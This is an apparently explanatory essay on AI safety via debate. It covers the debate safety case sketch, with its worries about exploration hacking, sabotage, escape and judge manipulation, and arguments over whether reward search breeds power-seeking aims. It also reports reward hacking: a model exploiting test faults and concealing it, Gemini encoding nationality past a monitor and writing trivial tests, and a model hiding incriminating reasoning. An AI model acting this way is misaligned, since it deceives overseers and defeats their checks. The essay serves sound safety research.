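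His most memorable objection was an analogy with basketball. Two players at opposite ends of the three-point line each try to score first. Their shots may collide above the hoop for a while, but if the shot is not too difficult, one of them will probably score. Two debaters that would each kill the judge if they could may block each other in the same way until one succeeds. The analogy makes a good case against relying on rivalry alone, but it leaves out that a debater that notices its opponent's plot can win the debate by telling the judge, instead of attempting its own attack.

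Christiano later explained how an overseer might keep up with the AI it oversees. *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, a summary of his discussion with a sceptic from the AI company Conjecture, describes a planning AI and a supervisor AI that learn from the same data and share one model. Training rewards the planner when humans, helped by AI, approve of the consequences of its plans, and rewards the supervisor when they find its answers accurate. Christiano saw no reason why new abilities should help the planner but not the supervisor. Shared knowledge makes the supervisor more likely to be able to recognise a bad plan. But the supervisor must still report what it knows, and its training depends on whether humans can rate its accuracy.

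Cohen's proposals place no limit on how superhuman the debaters are, since he began with a superintelligent chatbot and tried to make it safe by using a short horizon or a sealed room. According to Christiano, the ability required for debate depends on the threat. If a malicious AI uses concepts no human has, the honest systems must be able to handle those concepts too.

### The safety case sketch

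A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular way. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research, including alignment research, inside an AI company. Irving, the first author of the original debate paper, is a coauthor. They call it a sketch because it depends on research that nobody had yet done, and they did not think anyone could make a strong safety case with the techniques available.

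They assume that the agent is slightly superhuman, and they worry that it might sabotage research by reporting false results. Their core claim is that debate training can cap the share of the agent's outputs that are misaligned, as long as the agent does not deliberately underperform in training. Continued training would maintain that cap while the agent is in use. Some bad outputs would remain, so the safety case works only where a few of them do little damage.

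Buhl and colleagues use Christiano's earlier formal definition of such settings. Let ρ be the largest loss that any one decision can cause compared with the best alternative, and let *k* be the delay before retraining, measured in decisions. A setting is low-stakes if ρ*k* is small compared with everything at stake. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than ρ*k*√*T*.

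Suppose a bad decision costs at most £1,000 and developers retrain the agent after every 100 decisions, so that ρ*k* is £100,000. Ignoring a constant factor, the total loss over a million decisions is then at most £100 million, or £100 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the limit falls to £10 per decision. The bound is not reassuring if one decision could kill everyone, because ρ is then enormous and nobody would be left to retrain the agent.

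To keep the stakes low, the developers would run two copies of the system. One copy gives advice and cannot run code, and the company monitors its conversations. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection, on questions that would take people 5 to 15 days to answer, not counting computing time for experiments. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. They would avoid questions that involve value judgements, because human judges might be more biased on those.

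The developers use debate to assess every answer and action, and the system keeps learning from the verdicts. A version of the model trained for the purpose also checks the finished paper. The developers use the paper only if it passes several debates in a row.

### What the safety case assumes

Training must first bring the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much from any other strategy. Developers could look for diminishing returns from further training, but these might mean only that the debaters have settled on mediocre strategies. Buhl and colleagues have weak theoretical evidence that training can find better ones, because computers can find equilibria efficiently in some simpler games. A network might also learn something from many examples without being able to turn it into a step-by-step argument. Or it might engage in exploration hacking, avoiding certain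 strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a defence against exploration hacking a major gap. They set aside the further danger that the system might use its knowledge of how training works to manipulate the process, because they assume that the system is not extremely superhuman.

At that equilibrium, honest answers must also win. The safety case defines a correct result using an ideal process called M, which explores every argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each path. For the ledger of 1,024 figures, M would follow every branch of the tree, whereas a debate follows one. M would take far too much computation to run, so debate has to reach the same result with less. Obfuscated arguments could prevent this, and the authors hope that a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, will avoid them.

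That protocol needs the result to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of individual claims do not change the conclusion. Some conclusions are true only if, say, 100 independent claims are all true. Such a conclusion has a 37% chance of being true if each claim has a 99% chance, but about a 90% chance if each claim has a 99.9% chance. A judge can hardly be expected to tell 99% from 99.9%, so a debate about this conclusion could easily go wrong. The protocol returns no answer in such cases, which is safe, but it will not be very useful if many important research questions are like this.

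Even M could be wrong. Some truths may be learnable only by seeing many cases, not by following a chain of reasoning. A dishonest debater could also use a word in different senses in different branches of an argument, and each branch might look sound to a judge who saw only that one. Other forms of debate let the opponent question a debater about such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate does not.

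The human judges and the model that simulates them must also be reliable enough. Random mistakes should cancel out during training, but shared biases will not. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They suggest trial debates in mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, though success there might not carry over to questions without such answers. The team later proposed ways to avoid systematic human errors, such as letting debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased.

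The final assumption is that the remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster. Buhl and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that the system schemes and makes each error do as much damage as possible, then ask how many bad actions successful sabotage would require. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with a 1% error rate takes ten bad ones on average. If sabotage requires a hundred, the agent is very unlikely to succeed, but if five are enough, the safety case fails.

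This calculation treats each run in the data centre as separate, but the agent might interfere with the reset, or copies of it might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike. Continued training might also let the agent do more harm with each action. The agent could write papers that contain no false statements but mislead readers over a long period. The sketch names two other threats, malicious code hidden in the output and the agent's escape from the data centre, but does not analyse them.

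A commenter on UK AISI's post of the sketch expected the debaters and the simulated judge to talk a human into letting them out. The commenter also doubted there would be much of a usable window between an AI competent enough to help and one that was radically superhuman, partly because they had in mind a different kind of AI from language models. One author agreed that the low-stakes assumption was the weakest part of the sketch, and that the sketch should have put more emphasis on the chance that the safeguards would fail. This author was more hopeful that other controls could deal with such problems for a while, leaving debate to catch subtler sabotage. The safety case therefore relies on a capability window, as Shah's story does, but adds safeguards that his story leaves out.

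### From low stakes to high stakes

Buhl and colleagues doubt that the most dangerous superhuman systems will operate in low-stakes settings. Their most direct hope is that early systems, under careful restrictions, will do the alignment research needed to make later ones safe. Shah hoped for the same kind of help.

They also suggest ways to extend the safety case, though they say they are far from confident in any of them. A system could generate many possible actions and use debate to assess them before taking any, which would reduce the harm from errors but not remove it. A method for finding the circumstances in which a model would behave differently might help prevent exploration hacking and help developers create training data that resembles real use. The worst errors might also be rarer than minor ones, perhaps because human judges are less likely to miss them.

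Later work gives further reasons for caution. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues that alignment safety cases take their name from safety-critical industries but depart from those industries' practice. There, a safety case is used to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. In the debate sketch, training continues after deployment, but the analysis starts after the system has been designed and mostly concerns whether its answers will be correct. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

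The sketch requires an agent only slightly better than human researchers, with no concepts that humans lack. Part of its advantage could be speed, since it would do one or two weeks of human work in 12 hours. In the discussion under the post, Irving considered what would happen if an AI did develop concepts that no human has. Wei Dai, a researcher who has written about the difficulty of philosophical progress, had warned that debaters could lead judges into unfamiliar questions, where human reasoning is slow and often wrong.

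Irving answered with an analogy from physics. Suppose people know only Newton's theory, and AI systems have discovered a better one that they cannot explain to a judge. The systems might still be able to show that a question falls outside the conditions in which anyone has tested Newton's theory. The judge could then decline to answer it, and people would have reliable answers to the remaining questions. They would gain nothing from the better theory, a limit Irving called a capability cap. He thought people might manage with this cap unless success depended on the better theory, as it could in a contest between rival AIs. In such a contest, debate would not be competitive in Christiano's sense.

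## Whether useful work needs concepts no human has, and whether a judge could follow them

People would lose little from Irving's capability cap if AI systems could do the necessary work with ideas that people already have or could learn. People can sometimes learn a concept that no human has yet. Nobody had calculus in 1600, for example, and many teenagers now learn it. A judge has serious difficulty only if a debate depends on a concept that people could not learn from any explanation, or could not learn in the time available.

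### What the proposed jobs require

Checking code or research rarely requires new concepts. A debater that finds a bug on line 40,000 of a program, or notices that a study's two groups received different doses, has an advantage in patience and speed. The judge can understand the fault once the debater points it out.

Shah's planned training would start with theorems and end with the pivotal act. His conversation with Yudkowsky included a question from the middle of that training, whether a minimum wage is a good idea. This is harder to settle than many theorems, but economists argue about it in terms that a newspaper reader can follow. Shah added that the judges would assess the debaters' reasoning, without waiting to see how a plan turned out.

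Whether alignment research needs new concepts is less clear, because it depends on the kind of help people want. Yudkowsky imagined a system clever enough to give people a textbook from the future that they could use to build a safe superintelligence. The textbook would probably be full of concepts that nobody has yet. Shah was thinking of his more modest tools for labelling the parts of a network, but even these could turn up unfamiliar ideas. If the network belonged to an AI scientist that had discovered a new concept, the label might be a whole paragraph explaining it.

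Yudkowsky did not think such tools would be enough. He expected a really capable assistant to replace today's networks with something easier to understand and control. How many new concepts alignment research needs therefore depends on how hard alignment is, and Shah thought the difficulty of alignment was their main disagreement.

Yudkowsky pictured the pivotal act using megabytes of instructions that direct tiny manipulators to place trillions of atoms. He said no human could check what all those instructions were for. Much of that difficulty comes from their length, which debate is meant to handle. But the design might also depend on a new theory of how such machines behave, and then the judge would have to follow the theory too.

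### Yudkowsky's 2021 forecast

Yudkowsky did not expect language models to get far enough for any of this to matter. He imagined a future in which people experimented with descendants of GPT-4, a model that did not yet exist, and never got them to design interesting new things by writing out their reasoning. Meanwhile, a system called Living Zero, a more elaborate successor to MuZero that kept learning throughout its life, became better at designing complicated things and ended the world.

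His reason was that gradient descent changes a network in small steps, and he doubted that a path of small, useful steps led from writing text to doing science. Humans had such a path. Mammals reasoned about objects in space, early hominids chipped flint into hand axes, and children play with Lego. People then used the skills they had developed this way to write scientific texts. A network that competes to write text people like has only the finished writing to learn from.

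He expected that plain stacks of transformer layers, the components of most language models, would not learn engineering from online text as well as a smart human could before the world ended. He was less sure about models also trained on human ratings of their writing, and said only that it was not clear to him that they would ever find the deep patterns behind science.

He added that his forecast might not apply to a system that was no longer just a stack of transformers. A fairly small change in architecture might produce one, even if its makers still called it GPT-5. But he expected such a system to go wrong in the ways Living Zero would, because it would be learning "the more powerful and dangerous kind of work".

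Shah thought training on text would eventually reach the deep patterns, though probably too slowly to compete with other methods. He suggested that a simple variation, such as training a model to imitate a person reasoning well, might reach them sooner. He also expected researchers to find a way for models to spend more computation on harder questions, which earlier attempts had not done well.

### What AI systems had done by October 2026

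Mathematics is the clearest test of whether language models can find something new. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark that Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress, built from 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All of them were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 unsolved problems for their interest and difficulty. To solve one, a system must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time, no human guidance and no internet access.

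In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models tested solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample for $218 and proved another for $247. When Epoch AI then gave it larger budgets and varied the set-up, it solved three more. It solved one problem in all six attempts, once for only $47, and others in one attempt out of three. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

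Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. OpenAI published many of those solutions that month in a release of more than 700 proofs. Many of these results come with Lean proofs, but human readers still have to check the rest.

Published successes do not show how often a system fails. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao has complained that AI companies announce their solutions but not their failed attempts, and often leave the cost and the amount of human guidance unclear. Epoch AI's own runs avoid these problems and suggest that solutions of this quality were still fairly uncommon in September.

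Yudkowsky's forecast was too pessimistic about language models in mathematics. A language model found a counterexample to a conjecture that people had failed to settle, which is an interesting new thing. The mathematical results do not refute his forecast about engineering, because they do not show that such a model could design molecular machines. A proof requires no facts about materials or living cells, and a model can check it using only a computer.

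It is harder to say whether the exception keeps Yudkowsky's forecast from being wrong. The ability came with reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that leads to correct answers. This lets a model work longer on harder questions, much as Shah expected. It also goes beyond the training in Yudkowsky's forecast, because a model can be rewarded for a correct answer and not only for a person's approval.

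Training on chains of reasoning is a change in training, so Yudkowsky's exception for changed architectures, read literally, does not cover it. But he made the exception because a changed system might learn a more powerful kind of work, and this training arguably teaches that. It also resembles what Byrnes called RL-on-thoughts, although Byrnes credits imitation of human writing with most of what language models can do. However, if the exception covers every change that makes language models better at discovery, no result could count against the forecast. The fairest reading is that the forecast failed for language models as developers came to build them, though it may still be right about models trained only on text and human ratings.

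The results mean that the kind of debater Shah had proposed, a language model that argues in words, can do original mathematics.

### New concepts or new uses of old ones

A system that solves a problem the best mathematicians have failed to solve is superhuman in the second of the three senses, at least for that problem. It might still have used only ideas that mathematicians know. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by making a small change everybody had missed to a known method. Experts may need a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one.

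Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a measure of AI progress because many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved were obscure, and the solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, and calls their solution by AI a watershed. One of them is the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

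Even the unit distance proof relied on a deep theorem that mathematicians had already proved. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used an existing branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten further results by Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the AI with the mathematical arguments and OpenAI's staff with helping to prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs. If people could help write up the arguments, they could probably follow at least the individual steps. None of the arguments seems to involve a concept beyond human understanding. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI models were "changing dramatically" how mathematicians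 do research. The models were apparently using concepts that mathematicians could recognise.

This evidence favours the hopeful side of the dispute, but Epoch AI's benchmark is poorly suited to revealing concepts no human has. People had stated all 68 problems in human terms, and Epoch AI could use only problems it could express with definitions in Lean's mathematical library or short additions to them. Some of the October proofs may also contain new ideas that nobody has had time to recognise.

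Alignment research might need new concepts sooner than mathematics does. Mathematicians have accumulated useful ideas for centuries, so an AI has many to combine, but alignment researchers still disagree about basic terms. Shah and Yudkowsky spent much of one conversation working out what each meant by "corrigibility", Yudkowsky's word for a system's willingness to let people correct it. Shah had been treating it as two separate concepts. An AI working on alignment might have to supply some concepts itself, and a judge would then have to assess arguments that used them.

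### A judge from 1800

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, illustrated the judge's difficulty with a time traveller. The traveller goes back to 1800 and tells someone he played the computer game *Fortnite* that day. An opponent who knows just as much about the present says this is false, and the person from 1800 must judge who is right. Hobbhahn thought the traveller would have to establish that electricity, computers, video games and the internet exist, none of which the judge could check.

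Shah replied that the judge would not have to understand all this. A complete justification, starting from things a person in 1800 could check, might contain 2¹⁰⁰⁰ claims, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A debate follows only one path through them, as in the ledger example. If each claim splits into two, the path is about a thousand steps long. It might end with the claim that two balloons rubbed on someone's hair will push each other slightly apart, which the judge can test. At the end the judge still does not know what a computer is, but has seen the opponent's chosen objection fail.

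Hobbhahn objected that the traveller must show both that such a game exists and that he played it, while the opponent needs to defeat only one of these claims. Shah answered that the opponent must choose which claim to attack. If it disputes the game's existence and loses, it cannot then dispute whether the traveller played. The judge never hears why the unchallenged claim is true, and accepts it because the opponent thought the other claim was easier to attack.

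This works only if the judge can also tell whether the smaller claims support the larger one. In the ledger example, the judge adds two numbers, but someone in 1800 would have to decide whether certain facts about electricity make it possible to build a machine that follows instructions. The opponent can dispute that inference too, and the debaters can then divide it into smaller ones. Shah's reply depends on this eventually leading to something the judge can assess.

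Hobbhahn asked whether there might be concepts that people could never understand, and whether anyone could teach a dog quantum physics. Shah thought teaching the dog might be possible in a billion years, if someone first taught it language and logic. He accepted that dogs would not work as judges, because they currently fall below what he called a universality threshold, above which a mind can understand anything given enough time and explanation.

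Shah believes that a person who spent a billion years studying every step by which an AI had formed a concept would come to understand it. No judge has a billion years, but those steps form a tree, and a debate has to follow only one path through it. He compared this with chess. Working out perfect play by examining every possible game would take a person longer than the universe will last, but a person can referee a game between two perfect players.

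However, a chess referee already knows what checkmate is, and the rules define exactly which moves are legal. The comparison shows that a judge can handle an enormous number of possibilities. It gives less support to the claim that every concept breaks down into parts a person can judge, and nobody has shown that humans are above the threshold.

Hobbhahn's last worry was about subjects in which the judge already believes something false. If accepted physics were wrong and both debaters knew it, one could defend the accepted theory, which sounds reasonable, while the other would have to introduce a strange new one. Shah agreed that the false theory would probably win a short debate.

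Hobbhahn became less worried once he saw that the honest debater can show where the old theory fails before introducing the new one. Against Newton's theory of gravity, for example, it could first point out that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than the theory predicts, and explain curved space later. He concluded that, with well-meaning judges, debate's only real problem is whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge still has to listen long enough, because one who stops early may reward the liar.

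### A judge who does not know what energy is

In a later online exchange, a critic pressed Shah on a harder case. An inventor shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You say that perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss has never heard of the idea. The inventor plugs in a device, it runs, and your boss is impressed.

Shah saw several ways to respond. You could say the demonstration shows only that the box produces some electricity, not that it will run forever. If you know the trick, you can explain it, and in a debate between copies of one AI you should know whatever the inventor knows. You could also break your claim into smaller ones until you reach an experiment your boss can run.

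The critic did not think the last method would work without understanding. No practical number of experiments can rule out every possible machine. Physicists can rule them all out at once because they have abstract ideas such as energy and entropy, which the boss in this example lacks.

Shah then divided the argument into four claims: energy can change form, but nobody can create or destroy it; electricity is a form of energy; the box has no infinite source of energy; and these three facts together imply that the box cannot produce electricity for ever. The debaters would find a claim they disagreed on and ignore the others. If it was the first, they could divide it again into claims that physicists have tested the principle many times, that the results support it, that almost all scientists accept it and that there are good theoretical reasons for it.

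A boss could look into these claims, but some of them rely on the authority of human science. If an AI had been the first to discover conservation of energy, there would be no scientific consensus to appeal to. Shah recognised this and thought that a larger debate could probably do without authorities, but he found it hard to say what that debate would look like because he did not know in enough detail why physicists believe that energy is conserved.

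The critic replied that the case should assume the judge cannot learn the concepts at all, and asked what happens if the judge wants to know what energy is and nobody can explain it. The critic added that even Shah's first claim was inaccurate, since mass can turn into energy.

Shah did not try to make debate work for such a judge. His hope that debate can work at any level of ability depends on people being above the universality threshold, and they would fall below it if there were a concept that nobody could ever explain. He said this would not trouble him much, because he did not expect the gap between debaters and judges to grow that large. He wanted to keep it small by having each generation of aligned systems help supervise the next.

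The critic thought that such gaps already exist between people, and guessed that one appears every 35 IQ points. Shah answered that arguments between people are much shorter than the debates he had in mind, and that people usually try to make each other understand, which a debate does not require. Another participant suggested adding noise to a strong model to produce weaker versions, which would give developers as many small steps in ability as they needed. The critic doubted that this would close the gaps, because a small improvement in a model can abruptly change parts of its thinking.

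### Cross-examination

Shah also described a method for cases where the honest debater knows that a conclusion is false but cannot find the mistake. A debater can cross-examine its opponent by asking a new question of a copy that has no memory of the debate. A copy of the inventor that knows nothing about the box might say that all perpetual motion machines are impossible. The judge could then see that the inventor had contradicted itself, even without knowing why they are impossible.

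The critic objected that both debaters are the same AI, so whatever is true of one must be true of the other. Shah replied that only a dishonest debater has to change its answer from one context to another. The critic then asked why anyone would hold a debate if they already had an honest debater. Shah answered that nobody needs one at the start, because if the rules penalise contradictions, honest debaters win more often and training should push the debaters towards honesty.

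The critic still objected that training would now reward two different things, persuading the judge and staying consistent. It was unclear how much each contradiction should count, or whether contradictions on minor points should count as much as those on major ones.

Cross-examination reduces what the judge must understand, but the judge still has to tell whether two answers contradict each other. Suppose a debater says in one answer that energy is never created and in another that a reactor turns mass into energy. A physicist knows that the two statements are consistent because mass counts as a form of energy. A judge who cannot learn what energy is might penalise an honest debater for saying both.

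The method also cannot catch a mistake that the debaters make consistently. If the inventor sincerely believes in the box, its copies will endorse it too. Shah regarded this as outside the purpose of debate, which is to get the best answer that the AI's knowledge supports, though that answer may still be false.

### How far a debate can lead the judge

Byrnes wrote about debate in 2020 as a self-described newcomer who had not made up his mind. He imagined someone stranded on an island in a lake, 300 metres from the shore, with only a huge rocket engine that cannot be throttled. The person can escape by building a second engine and fixing the two nose to nose, so that their forces nearly cancel and the slight imbalance pulls the person gently across the water. In a debate, two very powerful persuaders should likewise cancel out, so that the judge is moved only by the advantage that truth gives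 one side.

Something other than the truth might decide a debate. Byrnes pointed out that an AI could be better at arguing for one side because of what it happens to know, or because one copy has a lucky insight. He thought that being right might be enough of an advantage to outweigh such differences, but he was not certain. Hobbhahn's example of mistaken physics suggests that the side that can use concepts the judge already knows also starts with an advantage.

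Byrnes also compared debate with private thought. Someone working on a mathematical conjecture may try to prove it, then try to disprove it, and learn from each failure. That is a kind of debate with oneself, but he suspected that it accounts for only a small part of thinking. People also notice that they are confused, look for patterns and play with ideas. Even when he argued with himself, much of his progress came from looking, while on one side, for insights that would help the other.

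He asked why a debater that could think well enough to find the best arguments should not simply answer the question. A commenter replied that one advantage of debate is that designers do not have to specify how the debaters think. That addresses the debaters, which can explore ideas for as long as they like before they speak, but the judge has only the arguments. Someone learning calculus usually works through many examples with a teacher who wants them to understand it, while a debater has a reason to teach only when it would otherwise lose because of the judge's ignorance.

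### When a machine can check the proof

Lean is an extreme case of a judge that does not understand the argument, since it only applies fixed rules to each line of a proof. Yet it can verify a proof that contains ideas no reader has met before, because the proof must define each new concept in terms of ones already defined in Lean. To this extent, Lean supports Shah's claim that a judge can reach the right verdict without understanding the whole argument.

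But Lean does not need a debate, because it checks every step, whereas a human judge follows only the disputed path. Lean's checking corresponds to the complexity result's NP case, which involves no opponent.

Epoch AI also had to prevent cheating, because a submission could try to redefine a term so that the conjecture became trivially true, or switch off some of Lean's checks. The benchmark uses a separate program to compare the submitted statement with a trusted copy and recheck the proof from the beginning. A human judge has no such protection against a debater that quietly changes the meaning of a word.

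People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended question. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's ten August results, none of which had been peer reviewed at the time. Adamczewski and Bloom give an example from another project, in which an AI worked on an Erdős problem involving the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with several technical meanings. The AI disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the question remains open under a third.

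Formal proofs can also be very long. The AI's proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages, and Epoch AI reports that a later version in Lean was 1.2 million lines. The Lean version had to build up from the beginning to a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

When an AI's proof has no formal version, even mathematicians need a lot of help to judge it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof project and notes that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. In the project's second round, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, the organisers used thirty expert referees to assess 39 submissions from AI systems. Two or three referees read each submission, so there were at least 78 reviews, and the organisers would have to repeat the work for every new system.

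Most of the work proposed for debaters has no formal version. A programmer can sometimes state exactly what a piece of code should do and prove that the code does it. But nobody has formally defined what it would mean for a training method to make an AI honest, so an AI that proposed such a method would still have to convince a person that it works.

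## Whether searching for winning arguments produces dangerous aims

Debate training rewards true answers only to the extent that judges prefer them. Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect this kind of reward to give a capable system dangerous aims, and Shah thinks it might not. When they argued about it, they had little evidence from language models trained on the results of the models' own work. Such models are now common, and some have learned to earn rewards in ways their developers did not want.

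### Three ways to win a verdict

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a program is safe to install. One could argue better, by reading the code closely and pointing to the lines that show whether it is safe. It could mislead the judge, perhaps by citing an impressive test that didn't cover the faulty code. Or it could act outside the debate, by altering the record of the verdict or persuading the judge to do something for it afterwards.

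Training encourages better arguments whenever careful work wins more often than careless work. But it can also encourage misleading arguments if the judge has a weakness that the opponent fails to expose. Suppose an accurate version of a claim wins 50 debates in 100, and a slightly exaggerated version wins 55. Reinforcement learning will make the exaggeration more common, even if the debater has no lasting aim and doesn't know it is misleading anyone. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), mentions a familiar habit of this sort in chatbots trained on people's ratings, which tend to tell users what they want to hear.

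During training, a debater might accidentally act outside the debate in a way that interferes with the scoring, earn a reward, and do it more often. Developers have some chance of noticing this and fixing the fault. But the debater might instead learn a general aim of winning and later, in a situation that never came up in training, work out that interference would help. Yudkowsky and Byrnes worry most about this possibility, because the interference might not appear until the system can do serious harm.

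### From skilled search to dangerous aims

The worry that searching for winning arguments produces dangerous aims depends on four premises: training gives the debater a lasting aim, the aim extends beyond the debate, power would help the debater achieve it, and the debater can recognize this.

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post written about three months after OpenAI described its reasoning model o1, argues that training a language model only to predict text gives it no incentive to plan ahead or lie strategically. Rewarding final results, the post argues, also rewards planning and strategy, because these help with hard problems. A commenter replied that developers were rewarding correct answers, not achievements in the world, so the danger applied only in part. The post's author agreed that training for real-world results is far more dangerous than training on mathematics, but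 thought that even mathematics could encourage complex strategy.

Debate falls somewhere between the two. The debater produces only text, like a model solving a mathematical problem, but it is rewarded for persuading a judge, so it has an incentive to learn how judges think. Still, a system can plan skilfully without a lasting aim. A chess program, for example, plans many moves ahead, but only within the current game.

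In his *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that developers want AI to meet their specifications in clever ways they would not have thought of. He sees no principled difference between doing that and exploiting a loophole in the specification, so a system that can do the first will also do the second. By the same reasoning, a debater that finds surprising good arguments would also find surprising faults in the judge. This is a strong reason to expect the search to find misleading arguments, but it does not establish what aims the system will have after the debate.

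A debater has more reason to seek power if its aim extends beyond the debate, because gaining power takes effort now and helps only later. Byrnes writes that AI systems seek power when they have preferences about the future, especially weeks or months ahead, but that power-seeking is not inevitable. A debater that cares only about a verdict due in an hour has much less use for power, which is why Cohen wanted to begin with very short horizons.

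The reward in a debate arrives at the end, so training neither directly encourages nor directly discourages goals that extend beyond that debate. A debater whose goal is to win only the current debate could behave identically throughout training to one whose goal is to win as many debates as possible, forever.

Byrnes doubts that developers can avoid the problem by building AI without long-range preferences. He thinks they might fail, and that if they succeeded, the AI would achieve little and a less careful company would overtake them. But he rejects the view that any powerful AI must care only about future outcomes, since people have a mixture of preferences. How much an AI needs long-range preferences also depends on its task, because a debater that checks proofs has less need to care about next year than one that plans a pivotal act.

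Byrnes's off-switch example suggested why power might serve a debater's aim. In an interview with Byrnes, Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, described a toy model by the investor Jaan Tallinn that illustrates the same point without any learning. In the model, a simple search for the highest score sends a box-pushing robot over the person who holds its stop button.

The result depends on the AI being able to influence the person and the person being able to obstruct the AI. A judge is always an obstacle to a debater that deserves to lose, so controlling the judge would help almost any debater that wants to win. Byrnes's estimate of more than 50% in the earlier discussion was about this premise. Cohen's sealed room would make the premise less likely to hold, but only if the debater cares about nothing beyond the current verdict.

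The least doubtful premise is that the system can recognise its situation. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is remarkably good at detecting when someone is evaluating it. To recognise a test, a model must have some information about the people around it and what they are trying to find out.

All four premises must hold for search to lead to a planned seizure of power, though a debater could mislead the judge without any of them. If each premise had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all four would be about 41%. They are not really independent, because a better planner is more likely to meet several of them at once.

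### What other systems have learned from rewards

As far as anyone has reported, none of the systems described below was trained through debate. They show what can happen when a system is rewarded for results, but none of them faced an opponent with a reason to expose it.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had access to the final model, a version it calls "railfree", and the model's unedited chain of thought. The tests consist of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR normally uses them to estimate the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time.

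OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested in the same set-up. Its long-task score was an estimated 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited faults in the testing software, obtained solutions it was not meant to see, and then tried to conceal what it had done.

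Taking a hidden solution is like acting outside the debate, and concealing it is like misleading the judge. A model could have done both just to score well on the task, so they are not evidence of an aim that lasts beyond it. The comparison between models also depends on how much cheating METR managed to detect, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published. Even so, the result makes it hard to assume that a highly capable model will respect the spirit of the rules that Byrnes and Shah discussed.

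Farquhar and colleagues ran controlled experiments on the same problem, called reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. In one experiment, they trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to handle invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. Another model read the rewritten text and penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

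After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model drew almost no penalties but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for some nationalities and to base its decisions on that tone. The monitor read every word but did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed too.

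In one run, the researchers reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in much the same way. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that rewards can teach a model to pass information that a monitor misses, but not that the monitor caused the concealment.

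In another experiment, Gemini wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for writing valid tests and for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured score rose while its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The set-up was artificial because the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer, to leave it room to improve. As with the loans, this behaviour did not require the model to have a goal beyond its current task.

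OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, respects safety and security boundaries more reliably, and is better at staying within its permissions. It credits changes ranging from the data used in early training to the grading of reinforcement learning. If OpenAI is right, more capable models do not necessarily cheat more, and developers can reduce the problem without giving up reinforcement learning.

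But this is a company's comparison of its new model with an older one that cheated unusually often. Transformer points out that OpenAI also found that Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. A model that recognises tests might behave well because it is being careful, so the tests alone cannot distinguish a better-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour better.

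### How much goal-directedness current training adds

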